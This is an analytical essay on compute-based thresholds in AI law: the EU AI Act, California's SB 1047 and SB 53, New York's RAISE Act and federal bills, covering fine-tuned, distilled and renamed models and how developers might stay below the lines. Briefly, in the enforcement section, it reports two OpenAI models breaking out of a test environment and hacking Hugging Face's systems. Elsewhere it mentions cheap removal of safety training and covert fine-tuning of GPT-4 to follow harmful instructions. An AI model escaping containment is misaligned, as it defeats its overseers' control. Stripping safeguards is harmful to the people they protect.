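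This power is a good reason to expect less bunching than with chips. Nvidia could sell the A800 until the American government rewrote its rule. A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has no such security, because the Commission can designate that one model without changing the rule. The developer gains only the time it takes officials to notice how capable the model is and decide to act. That time may still be valuable, since a model can lead the market for a few months and then become obsolete.

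To notice in time, the Commission needs information about models under the line. The 10^23 criterion helps because providers of models between the two lines must keep documentation that covers their computing resources and hand it over on request. Providers of free open-weight models are exempt, but anybody can download and test those models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can also demand information from any general-purpose provider. If the answers are inadequate, it can examine the model directly, including its source code.

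The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. It is supposed to do this as technology advances, but it is not obvious whether it should raise or lower the figure. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because developers can reach a given ability with less compute. But the class is meant for the most advanced models, so the figure may need to rise if those models use ever more compute.

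### Three models under the guidelines

A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating that it will cross the threshold. It must meet the general duties, and also the systemic-risk duties unless it successfully argues that its model is not among the most advanced.

Even in this simple case, it can be unclear whether the developer has to notify the Commission, for two reasons. First, developers may report an estimate that is accurate to within 30%, so the developer here could in good faith report 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that its model is below the threshold. Second, the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, but the Commission may require notification before training is complete. A developer that has not decided whether to release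 its model in the EU may therefore not know whether it has to notify.

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it further with another 2 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large initial training run, and any later changes its developer makes are part of the same model. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, and from then on it must meet the systemic-risk duties. Renaming the retrained version doesn't change this, and neither does calling it a new model that starts from the old one's parameters, because the developer has to count the compute used to produce any parameters it reuses.

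The rule is less certain when the extra training comes after release. The Act's preamble describes the total as computation meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells developers to keep counting throughout the model's life. A company relying on the preamble's wording could release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train it further and stay below the threshold. The Commission's reading makes more sense of the law, because releasing a model before the extra training does not make it any less capable afterwards, but the final interpretation is up to the courts.

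In the third case, a different company adds the extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This company has used 22%, so it is not a provider and has no obligations under these articles. The original company still has only the general duties for the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model it released. The modified model may be identical to the one in the second case, but nobody has to assess its systemic risks.

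The Commission could try to designate the modified model, but the guidelines do not explain who would then owe the duties, since the company that made it is not its provider. If the original company kept the parameters on its own servers and let the second company fine-tune the model there, it may also be unclear who made the modification. The Commission says that control over the parameters may help to decide this. If the original company is judged to have made the modification, its total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP because of its customer's fine-tuning.

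### The one-third rule at its edges

The result also changes if the second company does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute. The Commission then substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The table compares the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Original model | Second company becomes a provider above: original figure known | Original figure unknown |
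|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the smaller model, the threshold is 90 times lower if the second company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. The modification that used 22% of the original compute was below the usual threshold but is 60 times the lower one. The second company would therefore have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added. This gives companies a strong reason to find out the original figure. For an open-weight model, they can usually work it out from the number of parameters and training tokens, if the maker has published both.

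Llama presents the opposite oddity. Another company could train it further with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the entire training of the first model above, and still not become a provider. The Commission uses a relative threshold because adding the same data to a bigger model takes proportionally more compute, so a fixed threshold would be harder on those who modify large models. The relative threshold is fair to modifiers, but it also gives the largest allowance to companies that modify the largest models, where an improvement could matter most.

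The guidelines also do not cover successive modifications. If three companies in turn each increase the total training compute of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model by 30%, the total reaches about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether any of them becomes a provider depends on whether "the original model" means the first model or the version each company modified.

A developer might also be tempted to set up a subsidiary to do its later training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), published a few months before the guidelines, warned of a similar manoeuvre in which a subsidiary trains a model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use. The Commission covered the obvious case by counting any training done "on behalf of the provider" as the provider's own, but there is still room for dispute about companies that work closely together while remaining formally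 independent.

### Would a lower line be better?

Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses of rules based on the compute used to modify a model. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, companies can stop just below it or arrange their training to need less compute, and it misses changes that take little compute but make a model more dangerous. They were writing about such rules in general, but all three weaknesses apply to the Commission's one-third threshold.

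The last is the most serious. Researchers have removed the safety training from open-weight models at low cost without much loss of ability. One team covertly used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions. Another found that training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Changes that take little compute can also make a model more capable. In work that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning that takes less than 1% of the original compute uses less than a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold.

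The argument against a lower threshold is that it would cover many people who do no harm. When Williams and colleagues wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 in 2023. The European Commission chose a high threshold so that most of these companies would have no duties, and acknowledged that few modifications currently reach it. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that confirmed cases of real harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

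The burden would depend on the model. A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary modified model has to document only its own changes and data. That is not much work for one company, but an agency could hardly read the documents from thousands. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model past the threshold takes on all the testing and security duties, which few small firms could manage.

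Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem with safeguards. Removing them takes so little compute that a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch most harmless fine-tuning. A lower threshold makes more sense for changes that add abilities. Williams and colleagues suggest 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model as a possible starting point, which would be 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models. They call this "very high", but it is less than a third of the lowest threshold the Commission applies to such models. They would also treat it as only one of several signs of danger.

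Their main proposal would give a company duties if it significantly and knowingly changed a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register with the authorities and show either that the model was still safe enough or that it had added protection. This would catch the cheap removal of safeguards but leave some uncertainty about who is covered. It would probably not cover the third case above, because it applies only to models that are already regulated, and a model trained with 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations has no systemic-risk duties.

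The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for what others may do with its model. The developer could vet customers, monitor the data they use for fine-tuning, or require extra checks before large modifications. The Commission partly relies on this approach, since it justifies the one-third threshold by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that the provider should consider the effects of smaller ones. This approach works best when customers fine-tune on the developer's own servers. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot see or stop most modifications. Strict liability for others' changes might also lead developers to forbid modification, which would protect them from competitors as well as from risk.

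Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties for original developers, and regulate modifiers only if harm continues. That order is sensible for small changes to closed models but harder to defend for powerful open-weight models, because by the time harm is visible, the parameters are on thousands of computers and regulators cannot recall them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

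The duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anybody for ignoring them. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit in charge had 36 staff. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems.

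The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter if a company misreports its compute, because few people besides the company's engineers would know.

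The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In practice it has started more gently. It calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", and most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet the duties. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

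Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole life cycle. Taken literally, this lets a company that keeps retraining an old model put off the duties for up to two years longer than one that trains a new model. Egg producers who bought battery cages at the end of 2002 used a similar transition, which lasted nine years.

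Public accounts of enforcement so far describe questions about security, copyright and incidents, not disputes over whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It would be hard for outsiders to start such a dispute, because developers count their own compute. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, including how much compute a developer used.

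## American laws that combine compute with company size

American legislators set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and usually combine it with a spending or revenue threshold. California's first bill used the cost of the training run, and its current law uses the developer's revenue. New York switched from spending to revenue before its law took effect. Both states also had to decide how to treat copied, retrained or distilled versions of models that the law already covers.

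### SB 1047 and the copies of a model

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic dangers, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down their models. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

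The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The cost condition would have weakened the bill over time. An H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and the bill applies. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $98 million and the bill doesn't apply. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

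An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no cost condition. It covered any model that was trained with 10^26 FLOP or was likely to be as capable as one trained with that much in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, described how the drafters replaced this "or" with an "and", so a model had to pass 10^26 FLOP and also cost over $100 million. He thought the change "severely weakens" the bill.

The drafters probably dropped the capability wording because it would have reached smaller and smaller companies. Training methods improve, so matching a 2024 model's performance gets cheaper every year, and a start-up might soon do it for a few million dollars. A developer would also have had to predict its model's performance before training to know whether the law applied. These are good reasons, but only the old wording could have covered an efficient or distilled model as capable as the large ones.

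The bill had a second category for modified models, the "covered model derivative". It included copies combined with other software, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and some copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. It also included unmodified copies, so a developer could not exempt a model from the law by releasing a copy under a new name.

A company that made a derivative of a model took on none of the developer's duties. The original developer kept these duties and had to take reasonable care to prevent its own model and the derivatives from causing catastrophic harm. But it had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, so a company that published an open-weight model did not have to recall other people's copies.

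Under the bill, a company that modified a model became a developer in its own right once it used 3 × 10^25 operations to do so. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's threshold of one-third. But the American figure was fixed, so for a model trained with 10^27 operations it was only 3%. This made the bill much stricter than the EU rule for companies that modify the largest models.

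The fine-tuning clause also had a gap. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which at $2 an hour buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safety training costs far less. Read literally, the clause covered an unmodified copy but left out one that somebody had cheaply made dangerous. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, and the bill partly made up for it by requiring developers to protect the original against unsafe modification and explain how their tests dealt with the risk. An earlier draft addressed the problem more directly, according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, by counting a model's dangerous abilities even if they would appear only after fine-tuning.

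In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). But he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

### SB 53 adds up the training

In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). The threshold is still 10^26 operations, and a general-purpose model trained with more than that is a "frontier model". The count includes any later training by the developer, so a model released at 9 × 10^25 becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 2 × 10^25, even under a new name. The law has no list of derivatives and no cost condition.

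It is less clear what happens if a different company adds the 2 × 10^25. The model's total is again 1.1 × 10^26, which seems to make it a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, and neither company has. The model would then have no frontier developer, much as an EU model can lack a provider who is responsible for its systemic risks. Alternatively, the law could be read to count all the original training compute toward whoever modifies the model. A court would probably avoid this reading, because it would make a hobbyist who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model a frontier developer.

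SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report on each new model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It imposes heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

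The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could check this. The department can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency set a new compute figure itself.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. The paper treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing some of that evidence in 2027, in yearly summaries of reported incidents.

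### New York's lost distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. According to JD Supra's summary, the first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these if they had similar capabilities and their compute cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the $100 million condition and the distillation clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety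 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Californian wording replaced much of the text. New York seems to have dropped the distillation clause because the definition it was copying had no similar clause. Morrison Foerster thinks the changes may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once.

The distillation clause would have been hard to apply. Developers routinely train on text from other models, and much of the public internet now contains such text, so it may be unclear whether a model is a distillation of anything. Someone would also have had to decide when a student model's capabilities were "similar" to the teacher's. Still, the $5 million minimum would have exempted small projects, and the New York office could have used its rulemaking power to settle some borderline cases. Without the clause, New York's law has the same gap in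 its coverage of distilled models as California's.

The amendment also changed which developers have the heavier duties. Cooley says the original law applied to those that had spent over $5 million on the compute for one frontier model and over $100 million in total. The final version instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spends $1.5 billion of investors' money on training before it has any revenue would have counted as a large developer under the original law, but doesn't under the final version.

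### One family of models under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It then uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model on the large one's outputs. Later it fine-tunes the large model with another 5 × 10^24 operations and sells the result under a new name. At $2 per chip-hour, the three steps cost about $420 million, $28 million and $7 million.

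| Model | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | covered | covered | covered |
| Distilled version | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Retrained and renamed | unclear | covered | covered |
| Renamed only | covered as a derivative | covered | covered |

The distilled version falls outside all three because it is neither a copy nor a fine-tuned version of the large model, and its training took a fifth of the required compute. The first version of New York's law would have covered it if its capabilities were similar enough to the large model's.

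It is unclear how SB 1047 would have treated the retrained model. Its total compute is above 10^26, but if the original run always counted, the bill would not have needed a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The model does not meet the $10 million condition for derivatives, so the company might have had to rely on the clause about combining a copy with other software to work out its legal position. SB 53 adds the compute from the new training to that of the original run.

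A company can't escape any of these laws by renaming a model. Under SB 53, it may have a reason to keep the old name, because it must publish a new report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A large developer's own safety framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial, so the developer could avoid a new report by calling a big change a routine update.

### The federal bills

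Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, the bill used California's compute figure and also counted later training by the developer. It also had two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
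|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | reports on models and incidents |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | safety framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A company fell into a tier only if it met both conditions. The large tier required only $50 million in revenue over three years, a thirtieth of what a company at California's threshold would earn in that time. A developer with almost any successful product would meet that condition, but a laboratory with no sales would not, however much it spent.

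The July bill let the regulator raise these figures but not lower them. If better training methods allowed companies to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, the regulator would have needed a new law to cover them. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date.

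The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law among the bill's targets. By December Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that version with two newer proposals and reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

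Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

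The definition of a covered model matters more in bills like these than in SB 53. A company just over California's threshold has to write a report, but a company that needs approval may lose months of sales while it waits, or never get permission. This is closer to Nvidia's position under the chip limits, and it would give developers a much stronger reason to design models that fall outside the definition.

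### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that laws should apply to companies based on a measure such as total spending on AI research and development, rather than to models based on their compute. They reasoned that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability and that many dangers depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models' parameters from theft or what it lets a model do internally before release.

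Covering developers by company would resolve most questions about derivative models within a single firm. The duties of the company in the example above could extend to its distilled and renamed models, and nobody would need to decide whether $7 million of fine-tuning had produced a new model. This approach would not address outsiders who modify a published model.

The Institute for Law and AI has replied that compute remains the better first filter. This view has a lot of merit. Compute is measured for a particular training run, while revenue and spending describe the size of a whole company and are less closely tied to the danger. A bank may spend a billion dollars on fraud-detection software without training any model that a frontier law should cover. A small laboratory may train one very capable model on borrowed money.

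Neither the compute threshold nor the training-cost threshold would have covered DeepSeek's V3. Its training cost less than $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, and it took far fewer than 10^26 operations even if every chip ran at full speed. A threshold based on the company's total spending might have covered it, depending on where legislators set the limit.

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover, and a revenue threshold to determine which of those have heavier duties. This is a sensible compromise, since much of what they require of large developers concerns the company itself. But combining the two tests makes the heavier duties easier to avoid, since a developer can escape them under SB 53 by staying below either threshold. By contrast, a henhouse must pass every one of Proposition 12's tests to comply.

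### What a firm could still change

A company is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million. According to the legislature's findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the heavier duties are mostly familiar work for them. Timing could matter more, because a company that starts selling in January and earns $2 billion by December doesn't count as large until the following year, and a year is long enough for several generations of AI models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have largely closed this gap by recalculating the totals every month.

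Splitting the company to stay under the revenue threshold is harder, because all these texts count affiliates' revenue. SB 53 includes any firm that controls the developer or is under common control with it, "directly or indirectly". The July FRONTIER bill defined affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which taken literally leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well correct this drafting mistake, but Congress could fix it with a few words.

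Partnerships between independent companies are a bigger weakness. Suppose a laboratory trains a model and licenses it for $200 million a year to a cloud company, which earns $2 billion by selling access. If neither company controls the other, the laboratory stays below California's revenue threshold. Companies make such deals for ordinary commercial reasons, so it would be very hard to show that one was made to avoid a safety law.

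Companies could also split a training run between them. SB 1047 defined a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", so two companies that each did half could have counted as one developer. SB 53's definitions have no such wording, so two companies could each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model and argue that neither had used enough to be a frontier developer, though they would have to trust each other with very valuable parameters.

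Without a partner or any change in its structure, a large developer can keep its biggest model for internal use and sell only a distilled version below 10^26 operations. SB 53 still requires the developer to have a safety framework for the big model and to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using it internally. But the developer doesn't have to publish a report on the distilled model its customers use.

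## What AI developers have done near the compute thresholds

Few developers publish how much compute they use, so checking whether models cluster just below a legal threshold requires estimates. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. In mid-2025, shortly before the EU's duties began to apply, Epoch listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

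### Who has crossed the thresholds

OpenAI made eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu made two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. Epoch counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, so these training runs support many more products than the 33 listed.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models | Examples |
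|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra |
| 1.6–2.5 × 10^25 | 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus |
| 3.0–3.8 × 10^25 | 6 | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o |
| 5.0–6.4 × 10^25 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| over 10^26 | 2 | Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 |
| over 10^25, no exact figure | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

Of the two models estimated to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only Grok-3 is fairly certain to have done so. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

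The list is now about eighteen months old. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. The main projection assumed that compute for the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. But the largest training run Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than Grok-3's. Developers have probably trained larger models since then without disclosing enough for an estimate.

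The leading developers have trained models using more than 10^25 FLOP, which counts against the simplest version of the forecast. But they crossed that threshold when doing so did not yet trigger any duties under the AI Act.

### Looking for a cluster below 10^25

To test for bunching, a researcher would sort models into narrow bands of training compute and fit a smooth curve to the model counts in the bands far from the threshold. The researcher would then compare the actual number of models in the bands next to the threshold with the number expected from the curve.

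With so few models, the test has little power. Suppose the curve predicts five models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the researcher finds eight. If developers make their choices independently, chance alone would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. The researcher would need to find ten, twice the predicted number, to bring that probability down to about 3%.

Epoch's list shows six models within 20% above the threshold. This is the opposite of bunching just below it, since a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could have avoided the threshold by cutting its training run by a tenth. Epoch also mentions models just below the threshold, including Llama 3 70B, Yi Lightning, a video model from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The published table omits another 22 models that Epoch believed were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it, so the table can't be used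 to compare how many models fall on each side.

The estimates are also too rough to sort models into narrow bands of compute. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen 2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, nearly twice the true figure, and another model at 2.0 × 10^25 when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. Both errors moved a model from below the EU's threshold to above it, so estimates like these could hide the cluster a researcher was looking for.

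Hardware evidence can give yet another answer. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. But in a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would have performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

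Budgets can also cause models to cluster just below a threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, costs about $14 million. A start-up with $10 million for its training run can afford about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts its model just under the threshold even if the company never considered the AI Act.

The biggest developers have no such limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre could train more than 20 models like GPT-4 in a month. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that data centre could pass the EU's threshold within a day and the American one in about a week. A cluster of models just below a threshold would therefore be more suspicious if they came from the richest companies than if they came from start-ups. But the richest companies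 also sell small models that are cheap to run. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o mini took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission could run a better test, because it can demand the developers' own figures. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify them. So a cluster in the reported figures might mean that companies trained smaller models, or only that they reported smaller numbers.

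### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The best-known example of a developer reducing its training compute is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every previous version of GPT had taken more than the one before.

Epoch's main explanation is a change in how developers train models. Pre-training, the main run, used to take about 100 times as much compute as the stages that follow. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to teach models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting answers right. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using these methods can get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that would have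 spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages now spends $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later stages.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better one, but Epoch thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Experiments on large models are slow and expensive, OpenAI lacked enough suitable training data, and Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

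Epoch estimates, from projections of the company's finances, that OpenAI's overall spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that goes to experiments, which Epoch leaves out when it compares final training runs. Epoch also expected GPT-6, the next flagship, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers were expanding reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon stop being a small part of the total.

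The American threshold can hardly explain GPT-5's size. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until the month after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI might have been preparing for future laws, but the commercial reasons are enough to explain the size.

Dean Ball saw as early as 2024 that commercial and legal motives would be hard to separate. His Hyperdimensional article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold works against that aim, whereas AI developers already try to use less compute because it costs money. A compute threshold gives them another reason to do so, and Ball thinks this strengthens a trend that will make the threshold useless.

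Nvidia, by contrast, had no cost-saving motive for the A800 and openly cited the government's test. A similar statement from an AI developer would be stronger evidence than any statistical cluster. Pistillo and Villalobos describe in detail the incentive to stay below a legal threshold, but neither they nor Ball cites a developer that has said it sized a model to do so. Epoch's explanation of GPT-5 does not mention regulation.

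### Models withheld from Europe

A developer can also avoid a country's duties by keeping its model out of that country. Meta has withheld models from the EU, but its choices do not suggest that it was trying to escape the systemic-risk duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, does not let people or companies based in the EU use its image-reading models directly, though one of them has only 11 billion parameters and is far too small to approach the threshold. Yet Meta let Europeans use Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost four times the threshold amount of compute. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and its main dispute with regulators at the time was over using people's posts as training data.

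Late releases are harder to interpret. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes a delay long enough to matter in this industry. But companies also restrict new models for security reasons, so a delay is evidence of withdrawal only if other evidence connects it to the Act.

Withdrawal may become more common now that the duties can be enforced. The Commission can evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But a developer might not escape the duties just by stopping sales. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

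### Ability that the count misses

A minimum of 750 cm² gives a hen the same floor space in every cage and every year, but a training run of 10^25 FLOP doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, and some of the work that makes a model capable happens outside the training run counted under the law.

In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos tried to estimate the size of the gap and work out how legislators could correct for it. Their estimates cover fine-tuning, heavier inference, using one model to train another, and model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the enlarged version.

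| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none given | count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse, including distillation | up to about 10-fold | cut the threshold to a tenth, or cover every student of a covered teacher |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | cut the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Heavier inference | about 100-fold; 1,000- to 10,000-fold in maths and coding | add the equivalent training compute to the total |

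The 15% figure comes from a known relationship between compute and a model's error in predicting text. Error falls very slowly as compute rises, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. To reduce the error by 2%, the smallest improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos consider statistically detectable, a developer must therefore multiply compute by:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4% increase, rounded up to 15%. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning has the same effect as more of the original training. But fine-tuning on carefully chosen data can greatly improve a model's performance on particular tasks with far less compute, so the 15% threshold would cover disguised retraining but not this kind of specialisation.

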